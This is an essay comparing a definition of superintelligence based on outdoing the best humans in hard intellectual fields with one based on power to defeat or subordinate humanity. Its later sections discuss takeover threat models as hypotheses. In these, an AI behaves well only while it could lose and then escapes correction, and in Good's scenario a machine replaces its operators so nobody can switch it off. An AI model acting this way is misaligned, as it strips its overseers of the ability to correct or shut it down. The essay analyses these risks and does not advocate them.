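# Two definitions of superintelligence: outdoing humans in the highest intellectual fields, and being able to dominate humanity

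## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability, but people use the word for two different things. The field-based definition requires an AI to surpass the best humans in the most demanding intellectual fields, such as mathematics, science and philosophy, or in nearly all fields. The power-based definition requires an AI to be capable of outcompeting, defeating or subordinating humanity as a whole. Another definition, the group-based one, compares AI with large, well-coordinated groups of human experts.

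An AI might prove theorems that no human mathematician could prove, yet hold no office, own nothing, and have operators who can switch it off. It would meet the field-based definition if superiority in the hardest fields is enough. If the definition requires superiority in nearly every field, its ability in areas such as history and negotiation would matter too. It would fail the power-based definition for as long as its operators controlled the switch. Alan Turing pictured almost the same machine in 1951. In a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes, Turing supposed that people might keep a cleverer machine subservient by turning off its power at strategic moments, but thought that humans should still feel "greatly humbled". But *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI, quotes him elsewhere in 1951 as expecting that the machines would take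 control at some stage.

### AGI, alignment and disempowerment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence lies above it, though how far above depends on where one sets the bar for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets it at the level of the median human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it at the level of a well-educated adult. It scores AI models on ten equally weighted abilities, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people, with 100 percent standing for AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent.

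The unevenness of GPT-5's scores was more telling. It earned full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Researchers call an AI jagged when it far exceeds humans at some tasks and falls short of them at others. A jagged AI can be superhuman in several fields without counting as AGI, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. So today's systems could develop into superintelligence without ever resembling a person.

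Alignment is the degree to which an AI's aims match what its developers or humanity intend. The mathematician I. J. Good was already concerned with it in 1959, when, according to Muehlhauser, he wrote that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that any argument from superintelligence to danger has to assume that superintelligence does not guarantee benevolence. If so, we can infer little about what an AI will try to do from how able it is. Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition have held something like the opposite view, that greater rationality brings a better understanding of what is moral and a better ability to act on it, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would arrive at good aims unaided.

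Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the ability to decide its own future. It can come by force, as in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots kill every human but one. It can also come by gradual displacement, without a war against machines. Muehlhauser quotes a 1966 argument by Cade that nations would hand their major policy decisions to intelligent machines, because limiting what a machine could see would make its advice worse, and because nations that accepted would dominate any that refused. Disempowerment happens to people and superintelligence is a property of an AI, but the power-based definition links them by classifying an AI according to what it could do to humanity's position.

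### The four choices

Anyone who defines superintelligence has to decide what to compare, with whom, by what margin and on how many tasks the AI must come out ahead, and whether it must use an ability or only have it. Writers often leave some of these choices unstated. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that defining AGI as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side gets. These choices can determine whether a system counts as AGI. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper checks the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim was supported only under a definition based on task performance. It was not supported under definitions based on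 levels of capability, psychological testing or how efficiently a system learns new skills, and the result under an economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour.

A definition of superintelligence may compare machines with humans at thinking, achieving goals or holding power. A proof is evidence of thinking. Achieving goals is broader, and many researchers mean this by intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), describe it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Superintelligent*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example that separates thinking from achieving goals. Noughts and crosses is a draw with correct play, so even a superintelligence cannot beat a careful human on the board. But if it badly wanted to win a real game, it might sabotage the other player, and so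 get what it wants even though its moves are no better than the human's. Holding power differs from both because it depends partly on what other people concede. A head of government of middling intellect has far more power than the theorem-proving AI, which has none.

A definition of superintelligence has to specify its comparison class, the humans the AI is compared with. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, by Meredith Morris and colleagues, as rising through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles to a top level at which an AI exceeds all humans. "All humans" can mean each human individually or humanity acting together, and much of the disagreement about superintelligence comes from this ambiguity. For example, a chess champion who can beat every other player alive at chess would still lose a fight against all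 of them together. The class should also specify what tools the humans have. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test, so an AI that beats unaided scholars may not beat scholars with such tools.

Yudkowsky grades machines by the margin with which they outperform humans. A weakly superhuman machine beats most humans all of the time and all humans most of the time. A strongly superhuman one beats every human by a significant margin. The top grade is optimal performance, where nothing could do better, and it is needed because games like noughts and crosses leave no room for a margin. Breadth is a separate question. Genewein and colleagues do not call AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins,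 superintelligent, because each is superhuman in a single domain. Morris and colleagues sort systems only into narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed five of them. Breadth was also at issue in a November 2026 dispute. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that, after an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions.

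A definition also has to settle whether a superintelligence must exercise its abilities or only have them. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Morris and colleagues require only that an AGI have the potential to replace human labour. They do not require anyone to have deployed it, since legal, ethical or safety concerns could keep a capable system out of use. The distinction hardly matters in mathematics, where people usually show that they can prove a theorem by proving it. It matters a great deal for power, because if an AI had to subordinate humanity before it counted as superintelligent, people could apply the definition only after they had lost the means to act on it.

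If the ability to dominate humanity is enough, the definition has to specify the machine's starting position. A machine on a sealed computer can do less than the same machine with money and an internet connection, though perhaps more than its operators suppose. Good argued in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, that a machine could recommend who should operate it, recommend that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots so that nobody could switch it off. This would require a machine with its own aims and people who take its advice. The theorem-proving AI may have neither, and its proofs would not show whether it does.

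### From "ultraintelligent machine" to "superintelligence"

The idea entered the technical literature as the "ultraintelligent machine". Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the definition that Vinge reproduces, the machine "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This settles all four choices. The machine is compared on intellectual activities, it is measured against each individual human up to the cleverest but not against groups, it must win by a large margin in every activity, and "can" means that ability is enough. "All" is a strict requirement, since a machine would fail the definition if some human kept up with it in a single intellectual activity.

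Good inferred from this definition that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines, which could do the same in turn. Later writers call this process recursive self-improvement. Good treated it as a consequence of the definition, whereas *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) makes the capacity for self-improvement part of what ultraintelligence means. Good concluded that the machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition would serve no purpose if the definition settled whether humans could control the machine, but a machine could far surpass every human intellect whether or not it was docile.

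Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote fiction, was much less exact. He wrote of "entities with greater than human intelligence" but didn't specify by what margin, at which tasks, or compared with which humans. His candidates included computer networks together with their users, people closely joined to computers, and biologically improved humans, so the entity did not have to be a machine. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which is a difference in kind. As an illustration, he suggested that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might still produce no human insight.

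Vinge rejected the idea that Good's machine would be docile. He wrote that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. This is a prediction about power attached to a definition based on intelligence, and a reader can easily confuse the two because they appear so close together.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its standard sense. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), first written in 1997, defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom's examples of such fields are social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. "Practically every" is milder than Good's "all" and allows a few gaps. Including social skills makes the definition wider than academic brilliance, and a machine that met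 it would presumably be very persuasive. Bostrom left open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". *FAQ* (Bostrom 1998), posted to a mailing list that August, changed "is much smarter than" to "greatly outperforms", which moved the definition slightly from a trait of the mind towards measurable results.

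Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses a looser definition, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes. It covers any intellect that far surpasses "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom called this tentative, and it leaves the comparison class vaguer than before, because "humans" could mean typical people or the best ones. A later chapter again uses the best minds, this time specifying those of the present, "the best current human minds". The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* explains that the chapter also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, quality superintelligence does intellectual work humans cannot manage in practice, and collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Organised groups could therefore be superintelligent, though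 today's companies still fall well short, but Bostrom continued to compare them with individual humans.

Bostrom's definition is widely repeated. In *What is superintelligence?*, the economist Tyler Cowen put that question to OpenAI's model o3 pro, and the answer began with something very close to Bostrom's sentence of August 1998. Some who repeat the definition also add a claim about power. TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, in *Superintelligence*, a wiki entry for AI-safety researchers, quote the 1997 wording and soon add that such a being, given its intelligence, is probably beyond human control. That may well be true, but it is a further claim that needs its own argument. Good, Vinge and Bostrom all worried about who would be in charge once such machines existed, but none of them made being in charge part of the definition. The power-based definition uses the consequence they feared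 as its criterion.

The table places the three definitions on the four choices.

| | What one compares | Comparison class | Margin and breadth | Ability or exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field-based | Thinking: the quality of intellectual work | The best individual humans | A clear lead in the most demanding fields, or in nearly all | Ability, which the work itself demonstrates |
| Group-based | Achieving goals: performance on tasks | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | A reliable lead on nearly all tasks | Ability |
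| Power-based | Power: capacity to outcompete, defeat or subordinate | Humanity as a whole | Enough to prevail, over whichever tasks decide the contest | Ability; the AI need not have used it |

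## Superintelligence as outdoing the best humans in the highest intellectual fields

The best reason to define superintelligence by intellectual work is that people can check the work. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous unsolved problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. The mathematician Alain Connes said then that they were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. Mathematicians had chosen the problem without machines in mind, and they could check the solution without looking inside the model.

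The field-based definition can be applied without knowing what a model wants, so people who disagree about whether AI will turn against humanity can still agree about whether it has outdone the best mathematicians. The power-based definition does not require hostile motives either, but applying it means imagining a contest that has not taken place, which is hard to do without guessing what each side would try.

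The field-based definition is also close to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. We call someone intelligent because she reasons and learns well, and we would not change our minds if she lost her job. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the word in much this sense. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, intelligence is a general ability to solve problems in many domains, and it includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. But ordinary usage is less clear about a person who is brilliant at algebra and hopeless at everything else, and holders of the field-based definition disagree about this case too.

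### Peaks and breadth

Under the peak version of the definition, an AI is superintelligent if it surpasses the best humans in a few of the hardest fields. Under the breadth version, it must surpass them in virtually every field, as Bostrom's wordings require. The peak version is easier to test, because testers can choose fields where answers are easy to check. The breadth version is more useful for predicting what an AI will do next. For example, Good's intelligence explosion follows only if the machine is better than humans at designing machines, and a machine that has surpassed humans in number theory may not be good at that.

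Even a single field includes different kinds of work. In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers assessed the models' abilities in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). One of the ten was among the most important open problems in group theory, and Gowers had not necessarily expected to see another solved in his lifetime. But he doubted that the models were better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because they work so much faster than people that they would then have produced far more results. He also noticed that the models had solved nearly all of the most famous problems by finding counterexamples, which are cases where a general claim fails.

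Gowers expected these observations to date quickly. The one about counterexamples did so that November, when the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis established a general claim. AI's abilities within mathematics were still uneven in October, when the blogger dynomight (2026) described using AI for research in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*. Doing mathematics involves thinking of theorems worth proving, trying to prove them, writing the results down and reorganising everything until it is clear. AI could often do in minutes what would have taken dynomight hours, but it was still bad at some parts of the job. dynomight compares this to a faster plane, which doesn't shorten the trip to the airport. The overall gain in productivity was about 50 percent.

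"Better than the best mathematicians" can mean solving problems they could not solve, or being better at everything they do. An AI could do the first without the second, so anyone who defines superintelligence this way has to say which they mean.

### Wang's argument from the hardest problem

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued in November 2026 that an AI that reaches the highest level in one intellectual field will soon be capable across many. He was responding to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) and Business Today both report his argument.

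1. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 began to ace the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for teenagers. The hardest problems in it demand more sheer intellect than the daily work of most engineers and business people.
2. The models could not yet do that daily work. Since they had intellect enough, they must have lacked something else, such as knowledge of the domain, context and practical know-how.
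3. Over the next two years researchers closed many of these gaps. Models nearly solved coding, became strong at cybersecurity and learned to carry out tasks as agents.
4. The Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem that humanity has ever devised. The hardest problems in nearly every other major field are easier.
5. AI therefore has the intellect to surpass humans in every field, and the gaps that remain are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

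Raj takes "plumbing" to mean infrastructure, while Exame's *Claude resolveu um grande desafio matemático* (2026) refers to access to data. In either case, Wang means something that engineers can supply without making the model more intelligent. He then applies the conclusion to AI research, which he thinks most researchers would agree is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. If so, models will be able to automate AI research and improve themselves. Good needed no evidence that a superintelligent machine would be skilled at designing machines, because he assumed it in his definition, whereas Wang tries to derive this skill from something that has happened.

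He also wasn't advertising his own company's work, since the model that had helped with the proof was Anthropic's Claude. Hindustan Times points out that Meta's best model ranked below those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a leading index.

### Does difficulty lie on one scale?

The fifth step follows from the fourth if difficulty is a single quantity. Suppose each problem *p* has a difficulty *d(p)*, and a solver with ability *a* and the relevant knowledge can solve *p* whenever *a* ≥ *d(p)*. Then anyone who solves the hardest problem has enough ability to solve all the others.

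Suppose instead that problems call on several abilities. Problem *p* demands levels *d₁(p)*, *d₂(p)* and so on, and a solver with abilities *a₁*, *a₂* and so on has to meet all of them. Solving the Riemann hypothesis then shows only that the solver has enough of each ability for that problem. Settling a strike takes very little algebra but a lot of skill at judging what people will accept. Most of us would call it easier than the Riemann hypothesis, but a solver could prove the hypothesis without being able to settle the strike.

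Researchers have long disagreed about which picture fits human intelligence. Some believe in a general factor underlying all cognitive skills, and others in a collection of separate abilities. Amodei mentions the dispute in a footnote and leaves it open. The evidence for a general factor is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This is probably why Wang's inference feels natural. If someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, we would expect her to learn accountancy without much trouble. But that expectation rests on experience with human brains, and a model that learned in a different way need not have the same pattern of strengths. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory, a combination one would hardly find in a healthy person.

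Wang could answer that memory is one of the gaps that have nothing to do with intelligence. But if anything a model cannot do counts as missing know-how, no failure could be evidence against the claim that the model has enough intellect. To keep the claim testable, Wang would have to specify beforehand what counts as know-how. He would also have to explain why the ability to acquire it isn't part of intelligence, since learning is on Amodei's list and most others.

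Another doubt is that the ranking of problems reflects how hard they are for humans. People rank the Riemann hypothesis first because so many brilliant people failed to prove it, but the order may be different for machines. Driving, LeCun's example in the dispute with Musk, is easy for most adults and hard for AI. Claude also had human help with the Riemann proof. Exame reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, combined two mathematical ideas and guided their application before Claude went further than he could in the final stretch. The result therefore sets a minimum for what the two could do together, and a somewhat lower minimum for Claude alone.

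Wang's best evidence is that after 2024, models that were good at competition mathematics became good at coding and cybersecurity within two years, as we would expect if intellect was never the obstacle. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes the AI industry as committing extraordinary resources to a similar idea, that mechanising proof is the key to more general reasoning ability. So far the investment seems to have paid off. However, in coding and cybersecurity, as in mathematics, one can quickly find out whether an attempt has worked, for example by running the program or trying the attack. I expect the same transfer to other work with quick and reliable checks. It's much less clear that it will extend to work without them, and the breadth version requires transfer to both kinds of work.

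### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" imprecise and full of hype. His first requirement is that it be more intelligent than Nobel laureates in "most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Programming, mathematics and engineering have no Nobel Prize, so the prize is shorthand for the top of a profession. The phrase "most relevant fields" puts the definition between the peak and breadth versions, but closer to breadth.

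The other five properties go beyond intellect:

- The AI has every means of acting that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finish them by itself, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
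- Its developers can run millions of copies of it, and each takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or work together as human colleagues do.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A single genius in a datacentre would have the first property and might have none of the others. A model could reason better than any laureate and still fall short of powerful AI because it cost so much to run that its owner could afford only ten copies. The means of acting and the capacity for long tasks let a model use its thinking to achieve goals. With millions of cooperating copies, humanity would face something more like a population than a person, which is close to the group-based definition.

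The additions matter because Amodei's 2026 essay on risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the whole definition and gives it as the level of AI that raises concerns for civilisation. The essay therefore does not argue that being smarter than a Nobel laureate is dangerous in itself. Fortune (2026) reports that he asks readers to imagine a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

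Amodei also explains more fully than Wang what intellect cannot do alone. He uses the economic concept of marginal returns, which is how much one gains by adding a little more of one thing while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. More intelligence likewise helps little where the outside world is slow, data are missing, a system is too chaotic to predict, laws or habits stand in the way, or physics forbids the result. He expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits in time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

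His argument that biology still needs more intelligence is persuasive for at least some discoveries. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Missing experiments don't explain all of that delay. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. If he is right, what Wang calls "experimentation" depends partly on intellect, because a better scientist needs fewer experiments.

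### Proof, experiment and argument

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to show that an AI has surpassed people. A proof can be written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so nobody has to trust the prover, even when no human could referee the argument. The Riemann proof runs to about 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Tesla Mag's *La superintelligence arrive* (2026), and several independent checking programs accepted it. The Clay Institute also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and wide acceptance among mathematicians before it awards its prize, but these requirements add little to the evidence that the theorem is true. The evidence that the AI has also outdone humans is the long record of people who tried and failed, which is why famous problems make better tests than obscure ones that nobody had attempted.

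In the empirical sciences, ideas have to be tested by experiment, which takes time and equipment. Amodei notes that growing a cell culture can take weeks, animal experiments months, and long-term studies of people decades. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but not enough data to choose between them. If an AI proposed a better theory, nobody could show that it was better until someone had built a larger accelerator, so an AI could surpass every living physicist for years before anyone could demonstrate it. A fair comparison also has to account for equipment, because an AI with a thousand robot laboratories might make more discoveries than a human team with one and still be the worse scientist.

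Philosophy has no agreed test. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about AI safety and decision theory, discusses in an interview with the research organisation Forethought whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI to answer crucial questions about the long-run future. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how anyone makes progress in it. Dai also discusses whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that developers can train a model on mathematics by rewarding proofs that a checker accepts, but in philosophy they can only reward what some judge approves of. Philosophy may also have no correct method to discover, and philosophers may simply follow the habits of their training. In that case an AI could be more popular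 than the best philosophers, but it is hard to see what would make it better.

Recent experiments show how much a score can depend on the judge, whereas a formal proof gets the same result whoever runs the checker. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a language model repeatedly attack a definition with counterexamples while another copy repaired it. If someone defines a bachelor as an unmarried man, the Pope is a possible counterexample, and a repair might add that a bachelor has to be free to marry. Over thousands of rounds on 20 concepts, the definitions grew wordier without becoming more accurate. Human experts rejected many of the counterexamples, and a model acting as judge accepted about twice as many as the humans did.

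*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranks models by how well they judge philosophical arguments. Newer and larger models generally do better. For example, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 beat Claude Opus 3. A typical failure was to reach a wrong conclusion without much thought. These models are now old, and current ones would presumably score higher. But if the answer key consists of human ratings, a model would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with the raters, so a high score can show only that it has caught up with them.

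Philosophers' verdicts are mixed. For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students over three years and had them rate answers without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote them. The participants thought AI was good at formal logic and reproducing knowledge but weak at originality and working through opposing positions, and they did not regard it as a peer. Sixteen people is a small sample. Someone who has spent years on philosophy may also be reluctant to call a machine a peer, so the blind ratings are better evidence than the interviews. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has asserted that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs" (large language models). A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) replied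 that newer models seem rather good at grasping what a writer wanted to say, but neither had a test that could settle the matter.

Peer review is the closest thing philosophy has to an examination, and an article written mostly by Claude has appeared in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, whose editors knew how it was written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein explains that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, working with Claude like "a heavy-handed supervisor" with a doctoral student. Their joint work is therefore at the level of publishable philosophy, but publication does not place it above the work of the best philosophers, whose reputations rest on much more than passing peer review.

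Anyone who holds the breadth version has to leave philosophy off the list of fields or let experts judge whether an AI outdoes humans in it. Expert opinion has some value here, because people can often recognise a great argument they could never have invented. But it becomes less reliable the further an AI gets ahead, and past some point the experts may be unable to tell a profound argument from a subtle mistake. The peak version avoids this problem by concentrating on fields such as mathematics, although anyone who counts philosophy among the highest fields will feel that it has avoided the hard part.

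### Solving problems and understanding them

Even in mathematics, some of the best researchers think that solved problems are the wrong thing to count. Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, issued a joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major outstanding problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight.

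Their reasoning is that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually turn into a textbook chapter. AI can produce the solution without the rest. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, OpenAI's 166-page paper on Navier–Stokes had little of the explanation that mathematicians normally provide. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compares this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it. The Riemann proof is an even clearer case. Tesla Mag quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that for now we do not even know why the theorem is true, and Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered everything in the proof.

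The medallists were criticising AI companies, not defining superintelligence, but their argument applies to the definition based on outdoing the best humans in the highest intellectual fields. If solving a problem is evidence of intellect only because it usually comes with understanding, then an AI that solves problems without understanding them passes the test but lacks the understanding it was meant to detect.

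The best reply is *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* by Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist. He says that mathematicians range from people who mainly want to understand, and solve problems as a means to that, to people who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps. He doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. I think this defeats the claim that solutions are only a proxy. For many excellent mathematicians a solution is the goal, so an AI that finds solutions they cannot find has outdone them at what they were trying to do.

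It doesn't follow that understanding can be left out, since the mathematicians at the other end of the spectrum are among the best too. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two further replies on this point. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups took decades and fills thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it, yet mathematicians count it as an achievement. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. Doğan's point seems to me the stronger one, because the complaint about unexplained proofs applies to the AI of 2026, and a later model might also write the textbook chapter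 explaining its proofs.

One could test for that, though not as neatly as one can check a proof. One group of good graduate students would get the AI's explanation of a result and a second group would get the best human explanation, to see which group can then prove new, related theorems. A peak version that included this test would be harder to meet and would answer most of the medallists' objection.

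It would not answer all of the medallists' concerns. They also fear that if AI does the solving, mathematicians will stop passing ideas and skills on to one another. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) similarly suggests that there may be intrinsic value in philosophers coming to understand something through their own work. These are good reasons to care about who does the thinking, but they would hold even if the AI understood everything perfectly, so they do not count against calling it superintelligent.

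## Superintelligence as being able to defeat or subordinate humanity

People usually make a technology safe by correcting what goes wrong with it. When a bridge collapses, engineers find the fault and build the next bridge differently. The strongest argument for the power-based definition is that it marks the point after which this approach stops working. If an AI that outdoes every living mathematician turns out to have a dangerous flaw, its operators can switch it off and retrain it, but they would need its cooperation if it could defeat all of humanity.

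Any test that people can safely run has to happen before an AI can defeat humanity, and the results may not hold afterwards. An AI that would lose a conflict has a reason to behave well whatever its aims, because bad behaviour would get it retrained. It loses that reason once it can win. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, compares the problem to landing on Mars in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Engineers can only approximate the conditions in the Martian atmosphere before a spacecraft enters it, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they failed to anticipate something. They could send another spacecraft after that failure, but people defeated by an AI might not get a second attempt.

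On this argument, once an AI can defeat or subordinate humanity, people have nothing to fall back on if alignment has failed. Before that threshold, they can still intervene. The argument doesn't depend on the AI being hostile. Correction could still be possible past the threshold, since an AI that wanted people to correct it would let them.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that international security rests on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons. A government that fears another country's missiles can threaten or bargain with the people who would launch them. If an AI pursued its own objectives and could overpower a country's security forces, there might be nobody to threaten.

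### Outthinking, defeating and ruling

Writers who define superintelligence by comparison with all of humanity mean at least three different things. Some mean an AI that outthinks humanity as a whole, others mean one that could win a conflict with humanity, and others mean one that actually rules humanity.

In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, asks readers to imagine an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, that is smarter than "all of humanity together, than all 8 billion of us". He says this "would certainly count" as superintelligence, which leaves open whether something less would also count. The Future of Life Institute's petition against superintelligence, quoted in the same article, uses a weaker definition. It requires an AI to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all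 cognitive tasks, which can be read as outperforming each human individually.

It is unclear how to add up the intelligence of eight billion people. Most of them are busy with other things, many are working against each other, and no method exists for getting them all to think about one problem. The bar for superintelligence is extremely high if a machine must outdo what humanity could do in perfect cooperation, but much lower if it must outdo only what people can in fact coordinate. The lower bar also moves as institutions improve or decay. Adding up the intelligence of many machines is similarly difficult. A thousand copies of a model that coordinate closely are more like one large opponent than a thousand small ones, so Tegmark is right to count a cluster. Keep the Future Human takes something much like Amodei's country of geniuses as a minimum, and suggests that dealing with it would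 be more like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation than talking to another mind.

Under the second definition, an AI is superintelligent if it could defeat or subordinate humanity. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a related concept, meaning a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Winning depends on weapons, money, factories and each side's starting position as well as on thinking, so an AI could outthink humanity and still be unable to beat it.

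The third version requires the AI to have taken charge, which the second doesn't imply. An AI might be able to break into every military network and produce more than every national economy, yet be aligned by its developers so that it carries out the decisions of an elected council, reports its own mistakes and shuts down when the council asks. It could defeat humanity, but the council would still be in charge. The third version doesn't imply the second either, because a government might hand its decisions to a mediocre AI out of convenience and still be able to take them back.

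One might object that the council doesn't really rule, because it governs only as long as the AI goes along with it. Political philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, similarly argue that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, humanity would be subordinate to any AI that could defeat it, however well the AI behaved. But whether the council gets its way makes a large practical difference, and a definition that ignored this could not distinguish successful alignment from failure. The republican argument is more useful for explaining why people might object to building such an AI even if they were confident it would behave well.

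Superintelligence could also let a few people rule everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, warns that even if companies solve the control problem, they will have created superintelligences obedient to "a tiny handful of people". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover and human takeover as separate risks. AI takeover would require an AI that was both misaligned and able to overpower humanity, while human takeover would require only a person or group that controlled a superintelligence and wanted to use it to take over.

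*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a general reason to distinguish a mind's ability from its aims. It divides the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering the world towards an outcome. Two minds that start with the same information will converge as they get better at predicting, because there is one reality to check their predictions against. They need not converge as they get better at steering, just as equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides of a war. So someone who knows that an AI would win a conflict knows how well it steers, but still has to find out which outcome it would steer towards.

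Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that counting steering as part of intelligence builds the conclusion into the premise. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts journey times without driving anyone's car. The objection would succeed against anyone who inferred from the definition alone that an AI that predicts well must have goals of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that prediction and steering are connected because very good prediction takes planning. A physicist who wants to predict something new has to design an experiment, and may have to change the plan halfway through because the magnets are too weak. Any very good predictor would therefore probably do some steering, though designing an experiment takes far less of it than steering a civilisation.

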